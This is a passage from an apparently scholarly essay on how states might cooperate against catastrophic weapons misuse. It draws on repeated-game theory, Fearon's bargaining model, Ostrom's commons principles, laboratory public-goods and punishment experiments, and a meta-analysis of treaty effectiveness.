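| 4 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.93 |

A leader who is perfectly patient but has a one-in-ten chance of losing office each year, and who cares only about the years in office, has a δ of 0.9. The promise holds if cheating comes to light within six years, but not if it takes seven. Inspectors with no power to punish can therefore make a treaty hold by shortening the delay, as long as other states are ready to retaliate.

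Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, stresses that players must be able to tell cooperation from cheating. Mistaking either for the other damages cooperation. If retaliation is permanent and each round carries a 2 per cent chance of a false alarm, cooperation lasts only 50 rounds on average, even if nobody cheats.

The threat to retaliate must also be believable, and this gets harder as the number of states grows. Scott Barrett's chapter in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) explains why. Two countries that share a polluted lake can each threaten to resume polluting if the other does. When many countries cooperate, those that carry out such a threat all hurt themselves, so they tend not to do it. For example, other governments went ahead with the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases after the United States declined to ratify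 it. Biosecurity is a more extreme case, since no sane government would stop guarding its own laboratories because a neighbour had stopped. Punishment has to take some other form, such as lost trade or aid, and someone has to be willing to impose it despite the harm to themselves.

### When there is no second round

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) imagines two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, they may be unable to keep the peace, however long they expect to live in the same town. Retaliation deters only if the victim survives to carry it out, so a strategy like tit for tat (cooperate first, then copy the other player's last move) would not work here.

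For states, the analogue is a weapon that gives a large advantage to whoever strikes first. Let *p*₁ be a state's chance of winning if it attacks first and *p*₂ its chance if it is the one attacked. Let *c*₁ and *c*₂ be the two sides' costs of war, as shares of what is at stake. Fearon shows that a self-enforcing peace is possible only if

*p*₁ − *p*₂ ≤ *c*₁ + *c*₂.

Suppose war would cost each side 15 per cent of the stakes. If striking first raises a state's chance of winning from 40 to 60 per cent, the advantage of 20 points is less than the combined cost of 30, and some peaceful settlements will hold. If it raises the chance from 20 to 80 per cent, the advantage of 60 points exceeds the combined cost, and no settlement will hold. The threat of nuclear retaliation keeps the peace in this model by making the costs of war enormous. Bostrom's "safe first strike" is so dangerous because it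 would raise the advantage and lower the attacker's costs.

Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause war by themselves. European leaders in 1914 held extreme views about the value of striking first, but they had lived at peace with the same military technology before that July. He thinks these advantages more plausibly make other disputes harder to settle. His argument is reassuring about past weapons, but none of them offered a decisive victory over a great power with almost no losses to the attacker.

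Cooperation in the repeated game also fails when players don't care about punishment. In the formula above, raising the punished player's payoff from 1 to 2 raises the required δ from 0.5 to 0.67. At 3, where punishment is no worse than cooperation, no δ below 1 is enough. Members of Bostrom's apocalyptic residual who expect to die give the next round no weight, so no system of mutual favours will make them cooperate.

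Rules without a ruler can still reach such people indirectly. The governments, suppliers and universities around them expect to still exist next year, and they have reputations or customers to lose. A code could require these bodies to watch for dangerous individuals and could penalize any that fail to do so. Protection against lone attackers would then depend on what share of them these bodies intercepted, and deterrence would matter only for making the bodies carry out their duty.

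### Weakest links, sums and best shots

Who must keep watch depends on how individual efforts combine. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) distinguishes three rules for collective goods. Under the usual rule, the amount supplied is the sum of everyone's contributions. Under a weakest-link rule, it equals the smallest contribution. Hirshleifer's example is Anarchia, a low island where each citizen builds a stretch of dike and the sea comes in at the lowest stretch. Under a best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts.

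Suppose ten countries each decide whether to make a contribution that costs 4, and every country gains 10 if the job is fully done. If contributions add up, each one brings every country a gain of 1, so a country that contributes spends 4 to gain 1. None does, although all ten would be better off if everyone contributed. If the job needs all ten contributions, a country that expects the other nine to contribute will do so too, because it spends 4 to gain 10. If a single contribution is enough, one country might make it alone, though each would rather leave it to another.

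Free riding is less of a problem for weakest-link goods, because a country that shirks loses the benefit itself. Hirshleifer found that the shortfall is smaller for these goods than for goods that depend on the sum of all contributions, and that best-shot goods fare worse. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) confirmed this pattern experimentally in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*.

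A weakest-link good is hard to provide because every country must trust all the others. In the ten-country example, a country's effort is worthwhile only if there is more than a 40 per cent chance that all nine others will make the effort too. If their decisions are independent, the country must be at least 90 per cent sure of each of them. With 190 countries, it must be 99.5 per cent sure of each. A body with no army that only inspects and reports could provide much of that assurance.

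Smallpox eradication is the great success of this kind. Barrett's chapter puts the benefits at about $1.35 billion a year, for about $100 million in total international assistance. Rich countries gained too, because they could stop vaccinating, yet they volunteered little money and the campaign nearly failed. Some poor countries wanted to eliminate the disease but couldn't afford to, so these weak links needed money and help more than coercion. The last endemic case was in Somalia in 1977, when the country still had a government that could assist. Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods* notes that Somalia lost that government in 1991 and argues that the same campaign might well have failed after that.

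Barrett also classes defence against bioterrorism as a weakest-link good, because a pathogen released in one country threatens all the others. Each country receives only a fraction of the worldwide benefit of its own precautions and can't rely on its neighbours to take theirs. Barrett therefore expects governments to spend too little on prevention and more on limiting the damage, for instance by stockpiling vaccines. Bioterrorism also differs from smallpox in that a government might well want to keep a secret weapons programme or shelter a group it finds useful, whereas no government wanted to keep smallpox in its own villages.

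Greenhouse gas emissions are the standard example of a sum, because the effect on the climate depends on total emissions, not on where they come from. A small country that refuses to cut its emissions does little harm. The difficulty is making large emitters pay for cuts that mostly benefit others.

A vaccine recipe or a software patch is close to a best-shot good. An American charity, the March of Dimes, funded the research behind the two main polio vaccines, which are now used worldwide. When a single effort can supply a good like this, a country will supply it without any coordination if its own benefit exceeds the cost. But for diseases that afflict only poor countries, often no single country would benefit enough to justify the cost. Barrett cites an estimate that in 2000 only 10 per cent of research funds went to the 90 per cent of the disease burden that falls on the world's poorest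 people.

| Class of good | Example | What usually goes wrong | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | Preventing misuse of a self-spreading pathogen | One country can't or won't do its part | Aid and inspection; coercion if a country refuses |
| Sum | Cutting emissions | Large contributors free-ride | A treaty that binds most of the large ones |
| Best shot | Inventing a vaccine or patch | Nobody gains enough to pay alone | One willing funder, or a shared fund |

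Whether a singleton or distributed governance works better therefore depends on the type of good. A best-shot good needs no supreme authority, and several independent funders improve the odds that one will act. A good that depends on the sum of contributions can tolerate some refusals. The case for an authority that can overrule states is strongest for weakest-link goods, but even there it applies only when a state refuses to cooperate. If a state falls short only because it is poor, aid is cheaper than a world police force.

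Preventing misuse is a true weakest-link good only when one successful attack could ruin everyone. If each attack destroys one city, overall prevention is closer to the sum of each country's efforts, and a lax country of average size accounts for only its share of the harm unless attackers move there.

### Rules that users make for themselves

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent much of her career studying how people manage shared resources without a state or private owner. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi describes one of Ostrom's cases, the fishery at Alanya in Turkey. In the 1970s its fishers agreed to limit the number of licences and divided the water into numbered spots. Each licensed fisher drew a spot by lot and moved to the next one every day, so that everyone got a turn at the good spots. The fishers monitored and enforced the rules themselves, which was presumably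 easy because they would notice anyone else fishing in their spot for the day.

Ostrom and her colleagues compared many cases like Alanya. Among 25 irrigation systems that farmers ran themselves, 18 performed well, a higher rate than for government-run systems. Her group also found that the gloomy predictions of the prisoner's dilemma come true when people don't know one another, can't communicate and so can't develop shared rules.

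She found no specific rules that worked everywhere, but she did find eight broader features of arrangements that had lasted, which she called design principles. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) analysed 91 studies that had evaluated them. The table sets each principle beside the problem of global weapons.

| Principle | Among fishers or irrigators | Against a global weapon |
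|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends | Anyone with the means matters, member or not |
| Rules that suit local conditions, with costs in line with benefits | Farmers who take more water do more maintenance | Laboratories and arsenals differ greatly between countries |
| A say for most of those affected | Users meet and change the rules | The rules affect nearly everyone alive |
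| Monitors who answer to the users | Fishers watch one another | Governments hide military work |
| Graduated sanctions | A small penalty first, larger ones for repeat offenders | The first serious offence may be the last |
| Quick and cheap settlement of disputes | A local meeting | Diplomacy, often slow |
| A government that respects the group's right to make rules | The state lets the group govern itself | States have no government above them |
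| Nested layers of organisation | Local groups within regional ones | Laboratories, national regulators and treaty bodies |

Scholars disagree about how widely the principles apply. *Design Principles for Local and Global Commons*, a paper that applies Ostrom's approach to international cooperation, argues that local and global problems have the same underlying logic. *Design Principles for Global Commons* extends the comparison to the risks of emerging technologies and concludes that the principles largely hold but need modification. For weapons, the principles need the most modification in three places.

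Boundaries come first because they let a fishing community punish cheats by taking away their licences. Barrett notes that people can limit access to a fishery, but nobody can exclude a country from a public good once it exists. A state that refuses to guard its laboratories still benefits from the safety its neighbours provide. Its neighbours can punish it only by withholding something else that they control and it wants, such as trade in laboratory equipment or access to research.

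Graduated sanctions work well in a fishery because a first offence does little harm and is often a mistake. Ostrom's group found no case in which users adopted the permanent retaliation of the repeated-game model. Punishers lose little by imposing a small fine, so the threat is credible, and a fine imposed by mistake does not destroy the arrangement. Graduated sanctions don't help once someone has released a pathogen, but they can help a great deal at earlier stages. A regulator can fine a laboratory for a late report, suspend its licence for a missing sample and cut it off from suppliers if it refuses an inspection. These are repeated dealings like those that sustain cooperation among fishers. The approach fails against someone who never needs a licensed laboratory or a regulated supplier.

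The comparison is weakest on how many violations each system can tolerate. A fishery survives if poachers take 5 per cent of the catch, but one breach of a rule against releasing a plague could be too many. If 190 states each had a 99 per cent chance of keeping such a rule in a given year, the chance that at least one broke it would be 85 per cent.

The principle of nested layers is part of a broader case for what Ostrom and her husband Vincent called polycentric governance, in which many centres of decision are formally independent but may take one another into account. Whether they work together as a system has to be checked case by case. In the 1970s reformers wanted to merge America's many small police departments into large ones. Ostrom and her colleagues studied several cities and found no case in which a large centralised department did better than smaller ones serving similar neighbourhoods.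 But metropolitan areas were more efficient when only a few bodies ran shared services such as radio communication and crime laboratories. This suggests keeping patrols local and centralising the laboratory. That arrangement is closer to a partial singleton than to either extreme, although a crime laboratory has no power to overrule the police.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, lists diversity, redundancy and room for experiment as advantages of polycentric systems that a single higher authority would reduce. Redundancy is probably the most valuable for preventing misuse, since one monitor can catch what another misses. Experiment has risks as well as benefits when a failed experiment could cause a catastrophe.

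### Making the rules matter less

Assadi describes three ways humanity might escape harmful competition: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a strong advantage for defence. With a strong enough defence, people could ignore a hostile neighbour instead of governing it. In a 2023 manifesto, Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argued for defensive acceleration, or "d/acc", which means speeding up technologies that protect people relative to those that help attackers. Nielsen sees considerable overlap with Bostrom's principle of differential technological development, though Buterin puts more weight on using markets to achieve this.

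In the repeated game, better defence helps by reducing the payoff from cheating. If that payoff falls from 5 to 4, the required δ falls from 0.5 to 0.33, or from 0.84 to 0.76 if cheating goes unseen for four rounds. If the payoff falls to 3 or below, nobody gains by cheating, so nobody needs to detect or punish it. Defence also works where mutual favours can't, against people whom punishment can't deter, because it makes their attacks fail. Inventing a defence is close to a best-shot good, so one inventor can help everybody, including people in badly governed countries.

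Nielsen complains that neither Buterin nor Bostrom explains who would pay. Much of the benefit of a product that makes the world safer goes to people who never bought it, so markets supply too little safety. Nielsen favours experiments with new financial instruments, and mentions taxes on technologies that harm third parties. Governments would have to levy these taxes, and a country that declined could attract the dangerous firms. This would bring back part of the coordination problem that defence was supposed to remove.

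The deeper objection is that some attacks may stay cheaper than any defence. Nielsen cites an estimate that an American B83 thermonuclear bomb, with a yield of up to 1.2 megatonnes, cost $4.9 million in 1996 dollars, including development. Nobody could protect a large city against such a bomb for a similar sum. Cheap attacks are less of a problem where one defence protects against many attackers, as a vaccine does, but an attacker who can vary the weapon may force the defenders to develop a new defence.

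Defensive advantages can also disappear. In Assadi's example, the sea protected hunter-gatherers in the Andaman Islands from farming societies until people built ships that could reach them. A defence that only one side has can also help that side attack. Assadi observes that if one nuclear power could block missiles and the others couldn't, it might be able to conquer the world. Vaccines, software patches and disease surveillance suit Buterin's purpose better than missile shields because their owners have less to gain by denying them to others.

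### Why rational powers may fail to agree

Where defence isn't enough, states have to bargain, and Fearon asks why they ever fail. War destroys things, so a settlement that both sides prefer should always exist. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, one of them has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each side 10. The stronger state can expect 50 from war and the weaker one 30. Any division that gives the stronger state between 50 and 70 is better for both. Fearon argues that rational states miss such bargains mainly for two reasons: they have private information that they are tempted to misrepresent, and they can't commit themselves to keep a bargain. (He finds a third possibility, that some prizes can't be divided, less convincing.)

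A state knows its own strength and resolve better than its rivals do, and it can get a better deal by exaggerating them. Its rivals know this and discount what it says. Powell (2006) describes the resulting trade-off, in which a state that offers more is less likely to face war but gives up more. Even an honest state can have trouble proving its strength. Assadi notes that the United States might find it hard to prove that its nuclear forces could survive a first strike without revealing something that made them easier to destroy.

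Technology may ease this problem. Assadi mentions cryptographic proofs that would let a state prove one fact without revealing anything else. The same tools can also be used to deceive. In a 2015 programming contest, contestants wrote software for a disarmament scenario. It was supposed to compare a measured object with a reference and report only whether the object was a nuclear weapon, but contestants had to make it cheat while looking honest to expert judges. The winning program could pass off an object with very little fissile material as a weapon, so a state could have claimed credit for dismantling warheads it had kept.

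The commitment problem remains even if both sides know everything. Fearon's main example is a state in decline. Suppose it has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war this year but only 30 per cent from next year on. It values each year at 0.9 of the one before, and war would do it as much harm as losing two years' control of everything in dispute. If one year's control is worth 1, permanent control is worth 10, so fighting now is worth 0.6 × 10 − 2 = 4. If it keeps the peace, its rival may concede everything this year, which is worth 1. From next year the rival will be strong enough to demand 90 per cent, leaving the declining state with 10 per cent, worth another 0.9 in total. The declining state therefore prefers war (4) to peace (1.9). Both would gain if the rising state could credibly promise restraint, but once it was stronger it would have no reason to keep the promise.

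*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies this reasoning to superintelligence. If one state seems about to build it, rivals may expect to be at that state's mercy once it succeeds, and so attack first. According to the post, commitment is the more serious of Fearon's two obstacles here.

Assadi discusses a proposal that states deposit large sums when they sign a treaty and forfeit the money if they break it. This might work for environmental agreements, but a state that expected to dominate the world within a year would probably accept the loss. Fearon mentions an older remedy, in which a rising state gives away some of the sources of its new strength, as European powers sometimes did when they compensated one another for territorial gains. According to Wikisum's notes on *Explaining cooperation under anarchy*, Fearon later argued that the longer states expect an agreement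 to last, the more reason they have to hold out for better terms before signing.

An authority strong enough to enforce promises would solve the commitment problem between states, but creating one raises the same problem. States would hand over weapons now in return for a promise that the authority would stay within its agreed powers later, when they could no longer force it to. A state that doubts the promise has reason to keep some weapons, and if enough states do that, the authority will be too weak to enforce anything against them.

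## Laboratory experiments on sanctions and shared disasters

Barrett expects countries not to punish treaty-breakers when doing so would also hurt the punisher. In laboratory experiments, people often punish others even when it hurts themselves. Economists pay volunteers, mostly students, to play games in which each player does best by leaving the work to the others. The economists change who can punish whom, or what happens if the group fails, to see which arrangements people adopt and keep when a little real money is at stake.

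### One round of the public-goods game

Most of these experiments use some form of the public-goods game. In the version used in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008), four players each start a round with 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project returns 0.4 tokens to each player, whether or not they contributed. A contributor therefore loses 0.6 tokens for each token contributed, while the other three players gain 1.2 in total.

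If all four players contribute everything, each ends the round with 32 tokens. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If three contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the three end with 24 each and the fourth, the free-rider, ends with 44.

In the version with punishment, players then see what the others gave and can pay to reduce anyone's earnings. Each token spent takes three from the target. If the three contributors spend 2 tokens each on the free-rider, the free-rider falls from 44 to 26, which is less than the 32 that contributing would have earned. But the contributors fall from 24 to 22. They recover the money only if the free-rider contributes more in later rounds, and a contributor who left the punishing to the other two would gain just as much from those contributions. Theorists call such a person a second-order free-rider.

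Herrmann and colleagues adapted this design from a 2002 experiment by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, in which players never met the same person twice, so punishers could not benefit if the people they punished reformed. They punished anyway, and cooperation flourished, but it broke down when punishment was impossible. Fehr and Gächter attributed the punishment to negative emotions towards free-riders. This makes the result harder to apply to governments, which have to justify the cost of sanctions to people who may not be angry.

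An earlier experiment, *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992), tested whether groups need an outside enforcer. Hobbes had held that covenants without the sword are only words. The players shared a resource that each was tempted to overuse, like the fishers and irrigators Ostrom had studied in the field. According to the conference version, which has the same title, some groups could talk (once or repeatedly), others could only sanction one another, and others could do both. Only group members could impose sanctions. The published paper concludes in its subtitle that self-governance is possible.

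### Moving to where the sanctions are

Fehr and Gächter's players had to accept the experimenters' rules. States can refuse to join a system of sanctions, so it matters whether people would choose to live under one. In 2006 Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach tested this with 84 participants, who played 30 rounds in seven groups of 12. Before each round, everyone chose between a community where members could reward and punish one another and one where they could not.

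At first only 37 per cent of participants chose the community with sanctions. Before the fifth round its members earned about 37 tokens a round, compared with 43 in the community without sanctions. From then on they earned 47, compared with 41. By the last round 93 per cent of participants had joined the community with sanctions, where they gave an average of 19.3 of their 20 tokens, while the few who remained outside gave 3.2.

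The original study was small, so Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023) repeated it exactly in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, with 1,008 participants in seven European cities. The result met all their preregistered criteria in Bologna, Nuremberg, Utrecht, Valencia and Zurich. In Oxford only 64 per cent had chosen sanctions by the last round, and in both Oxford and Warsaw the advantage in earnings was not statistically significant. Valencia is a partial success at best, because the 92 per cent of players who ended up under sanctions there contributed only about half their tokens.

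Few people had to enforce the rule. In the original experiment, about 22 per cent of high contributors punished low ones, and in the seven repeats the figure ranged from 16 to 30 per cent. This is encouraging for distributed governance, since a rule may survive even if most members never enforce it. The early losses are less encouraging, because somebody has to bear them before the arrangement becomes beneficial, much as the first followers of Bostrom's self-enforcing moral code would.

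Players who stayed out of the community with sanctions contributed little to their own community's project and earned less as a result, but they could not harm those who had joined. A country that stays out of an agreement on dangerous pathogens could harm every member. If 7 per cent of some 190 states stayed out, as 7 per cent of players did in the original experiment, nobody would be enforcing the rules in about 14 countries. Migration towards sanctions can produce a large membership, but the coverage test requires nearly every country to join.

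### Punishing the wrong people

Lo Iacono and colleagues warn against applying their result to places with different cultural traditions. The pandemic forced them to cancel planned sessions in New York, Santiago and Abu Dhabi. Their warning is well founded, because Herrmann and colleagues had already found very large differences between cities. Herrmann's team had 1,120 undergraduates in 16 participant pools play the four-player game for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. The students were similar in age and social background, and the rules were the same everywhere.

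| City | Average contribution without punishment (of 20) | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Punishment raised contributions in 11 of the 16 pools, though the evidence was weak in some of them, and made no significant difference in the other five. Players in every pool punished free-riders about equally hard, but the pools differed in how much players also punished people who had given as much as they had, or more. Herrmann and colleagues call this antisocial punishment. The more antisocial punishment a pool had, the less its members contributed (a rank correlation of −0.90).

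Revenge explains part of the antisocial punishment. Players didn't learn who had punished them, but a free-rider could guess that it was one of the generous players and punish them in return. Across all the participant pools, people who were punished more in one round did more antisocial punishing in the next. Other motives may have contributed, such as resentment of people who make others look stingy.

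Engelmann and Nikiforakis (2012), in *In the long-run we are all dead*, note that earlier evidence favoured peer punishment provided that the players interact for a long time and nobody can avenge a punishment. States meet the first condition but not the second. Governments usually know who has sanctioned them, and a government under sanctions for hiding a laboratory could retaliate against the governments that exposed it.

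Antisocial punishment was also heavier in participant pools from countries with a weak rule of law and weak norms against cheating on taxes, benefits and fares. Herrmann and colleagues infer that informal sanctions work better where courts and police work well, so the two complement rather than replace each other. They add that the damage done by revenge helps to explain why modern societies leave punishment to the state. The link between informal sanctions and the rule of law is probably the most useful laboratory result for the dispute over a singleton. It is a problem for supporters of distributed governance, because states have no courts or police above them. But it is a correlation across 16 groups of students, and professional diplomats acting under instructions may take revenge less readily than students do.

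### Paying for a police force

If peers punish badly, a group could pay someone else to do it. Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012), in *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, gave players both options. Each player in a group of five could contribute €0.50 or nothing to a pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 3.1 and shared equally. A player could also sit out the round and receive a guaranteed €0.40. If everyone contributed and nobody spent anything on punishment, each player earned €1.05.

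Players who chose peer punishment saw the contributions first, then paid €0.50 for each offender they fined. Players could instead pay a €0.50 tax to support what the instructions called "police", before anyone knew whether there would be offenders. Each offender then lost €1 for every player who had paid the tax.

When nobody offends, peer punishment costs nothing, but the police tax is still due. The two systems cost the same with one offender, and the police are cheaper with two or more because each taxpayer pays €0.50 regardless of the number of offenders. A standing inspectorate or an international force has the same cost structure as the police in this game. Governments have to pay for it even in years without offenders, which would ideally be every year for a danger like catastrophic misuse.

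For ten rounds of the main game, players could decline to pay for punishment without penalty. They used both peer punishment and the police sparingly, the police slightly more. The experimenters then introduced second-order punishment, fining people who contributed to the pot but didn't pay for punishment the same amount as free-riders. Peer punishment almost vanished. Across eight groups, a majority of the group paid for the police 87.5 per cent of the time in the last ten rounds.

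In this settled outcome, with all five players contributing and paying the tax, each could earn only €0.55. Where the police were the only form of punishment, average earnings fell by about a third when the extra fines were introduced. Each player would have earned €0.50 more per round if all had stopped paying the tax but kept contributing. But a player who stopped alone while the other four paid would have saved €0.50 and lost €4 in fines, and sitting out paid less than staying in. Traulsen and colleagues describe the taxpayers as enforcing one another's support, and compare the result to Hobbes's reason for having a sovereign, which was to prevent the worst for all rather than achieve the best.

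The word "prefer" in the title needs qualifying, because players overwhelmingly chose the police only once the experimenters had ruled that people who didn't pay for punishment would be fined too. The groups didn't have to agree to that rule themselves. Among states, agreeing to such a rule is the hardest step, since it means punishing a country that keeps the rules but won't help enforce them. But the high cost of policing is partly an artefact of the mechanism tested. Traulsen and colleagues copied a deliberately simple one from a mathematical model to test it, and they point out that other designs are cheaper, such as punishing only the worst offender.

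The trap still deserves attention because it is a small case of lock-in. It held without a tyrant because each of the five people had good reason to keep paying as long as the others did. A central enforcer that states had to fund or face sanctions might also persist after the danger had passed or a better arrangement had become available.

### Losing everything together

In all these games, players lose a few tokens in a bad round and then play another. Milinski, one of the researchers behind the police experiment, had earlier built a game around a single large loss with Sommerfeld and other colleagues, described in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008). Six players each receive €40 and put €0, €2 or €4 into a climate fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reaches €120 by the end, they keep their remaining money, and the fund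 pays for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it doesn't, they lose all their remaining money with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent, depending on the group.

A player who gives a fair share of €20 has €20 left to take home. In a group that fails, a player who gives nothing can expect €4 if the risk of losing everything is 90 per cent, €20 if it is 50 per cent and €36 if it is 10 per cent, so it makes sense to gamble when the risk is low. At 90 per cent, failing is an obvious mistake, yet only about half the groups reached the target. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (2018) reports that figure and repeats the 90 per cent version as a baseline for games in which players started with between €20 and €60. As its title indicates, that inequality led to an unfair division of the effort.

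This suggests that a shared danger does not produce cooperation by itself. The six players knew the size of the target, the deadline and the odds, and none wanted to lose. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020) found better outcomes when players could tell one another how they felt and what they expected, even in culturally mixed groups. Communication kept cooperative players contributing after their group had fallen behind, but it did not sway committed free-riders.

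### When nobody knows where the edge is

People rarely know exactly how much they must do to avert a real disaster. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg found in 2012 that uncertainty about how bad a disaster would be made no difference to cooperation, but uncertainty about where the threshold lay caused cooperation to collapse. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), they measured how much uncertainty about the threshold it takes to cause this collapse, using 500 students at the University of Magdeburg in 50 groups of ten.

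Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each for the group's pool. Every chip in the pool paid €0.05 to each of the ten players. If the pool fell short of a threshold number of chips, every player lost €15. Some groups knew that the threshold was 150. The others knew only that it lay in a range centred on 150, with every value equally likely, and a computerised wheel picked the value at the end. Players first announced non-binding pledges and then contributed once.

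An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. If the range is 10 chips wide, each additional chip within it cuts the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50 to a player who would lose €15. If the range is 20 chips wide, the same chip is worth only €0.75. The buyer breaks even when the range is 15/0.95, or about 15.8, chips wide. If the range is narrower than that, a player who expects the others to do their part should do the same, but if it is wider, the group is back in a prisoner's dilemma.

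| Threshold | Value to the buyer of the risk one chip removes | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 for the chip that completes the target | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | None | 18% |

The six other groups in the second row had at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping. In the last three rows only one group out of 30 had any chance, of about 7 per cent. Yet full cooperation would have paid even with the widest range: ten players who bought every chip would have gone home with €30 each, against €16 if nobody had bought any. (Both sums include €20 that players could not spend on chips.)

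The fall is sudden, which suggests that research to locate a danger may greatly reduce uncertainty without preventing disaster. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 removed four-fifths of the uncertainty but didn't help anyone avoid disaster. For catastrophic misuse, the uncertainty is probably much wider than any in the experiment. Bostrom's guess about how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation spans several orders of magnitude, and a government can't tell whether its next precaution will be the one that prevents catastrophe.

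*Negotiating to Avoid "Gradual" versus "Dangerous" Climate Change* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) compared games with an uncertain threshold for disaster to games with no threshold. Players gave more when they knew a threshold existed, though not reliably enough to avoid disaster.

Where fear of the disaster is too weak a motive, Barrett and Dannenberg recommend that countries add penalties of their own, such as trade restrictions. In their game, these penalties could be mild. With a range of 20 chips, an expensive chip costs its buyer €0.20 more than it is worth to them, so a fine of slightly more than €0.20 for each missing chip would make full contribution worthwhile for a player who expected the others to contribute fully. With a range of 100, the fine would have to exceed €0.80. A body that can count chips and collect small sums could impose either fine without being able to overpower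 its members.

Both threshold games are also more forgiving than a weakest-link problem. If two of the ten players buy nothing, the other eight can still reach 150 chips. Players can withhold their own contributions but can't undo anyone else's, and they all lose money if the disaster happens. The games are fair models of governments that neglect their duties, but they leave out anyone who would spend money to cause the disaster.

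### Central or peer enforcement

In the experiments, peer punishment tends to cost less when offences are rare, but a central punisher tends to be more stable, provided that everyone has to fund it. The case for centralising is strongest where punished players take revenge, and in that respect relations between states look more like Athens or Muscat than Boston. If a common body imposed the agreed fines, an offender would have no single accuser to retaliate against.

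But the "police" in Traulsen and colleagues' game were a rule in a computer program. Innocent players were never fined, nobody could bribe the police, and the tax could not rise. No player was strong enough to refuse a fine either, so the game leaves out Craig's problem of how to coerce a nuclear power. It tests whether people will pay for honest enforcement that always works, and most would. Whether an institution run by people could provide such enforcement is a harder question, and the test of restraint depends on the answer.

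In the public-goods games, every fine also came after the players had contributed and was based on an exact record of what each had given. Fines like these suit the routine duties that graduated sanctions cover, such as reporting and admitting inspectors. For those duties, the results support a modest central body with automatic penalties and compulsory dues. They give much less support to a supreme authority, because no player in these games faced a punisher who could change the rules.

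## What agreements between states have achieved and where they failed

Governments have made more than 250,000 treaties, but researchers have measured the effects of very few. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) gathered 224 quantitative studies of treaties between more than two countries and pooled the 82 of higher quality in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. The work covers 53 treaties, about one in 5,000 of the total, and 199 estimates of their effects.

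Treaties on trade and finance have consistently had the effects their drafters wanted, but treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security have had no measurable effect, and a few may have done harm. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, singles out the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which studies link to more child labour. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade was associated with a fall in child labour, although it does not deal with children. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit and face few consequences when they ignore them.

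For treaties outside trade and finance, the researchers also compared four design features: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency rules and enforcement (such as financial sanctions or expulsion). Only enforcement was associated with better results. This fits the laboratory evidence for automatic penalties and counts against the idea that inspectors alone can sustain a treaty. In the repeated game, inspectors help only if other states are ready to retaliate, and states apparently often aren't ready unless they have agreed on a penalty beforehand.

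Treaties also tended to have less effect the more countries negotiated them, perhaps because the drafters had to weaken the terms until everyone could accept them. An agreement against catastrophic misuse needs nearly every country, so its drafters can't avoid this problem by inviting fewer countries.

Security treaties, however, may have had effects that the review could not detect. To compare outcomes as different as child labour and migration, Hoffman and colleagues converted each one to a Z-statistic, which is an estimated effect divided by its standard error. For an effect of the same size, a study with four times as many observations gives roughly twice the Z-statistic. Few countries try to build nuclear weapons, so a treaty that stopped most of them could be hard to distinguish from a useless one. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that many of the treaties may not have been studied rigorously.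 The review also excluded treaties between two countries, including the main American–Soviet agreements on nuclear arms.

### The spread of nuclear weapons

As a presidential candidate in 1960, John F. Kennedy warned that 10, 15 or 20 nations would have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964, but only five did (Carnegie Endowment, *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation*, 2003). In March 1963 he said there could be as many as 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s (Gard, *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*, 2012), whereas even today there are nine.

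Lavoy (2004), in *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation*, traces the 1963 forecast to a secret memorandum in which the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, named eight states that might become nuclear powers by 1973.

| State | Years to a first test, as estimated in 1963 | Motivation, as judged in 1963 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0–1 | High | Tested in 1964 |
| Israel | 2–3 | Moderate to high | Probably had weapons by the late 1960s |
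| Sweden | 2–3 | Unclear | Never built any |
| India | 4–5 | Low, but depends on China | Tested in 1974 |
| West Germany | 4–5 | Moderate | Never built any |
| Japan | 5–6 | Very low, but depends on China | Never built any |
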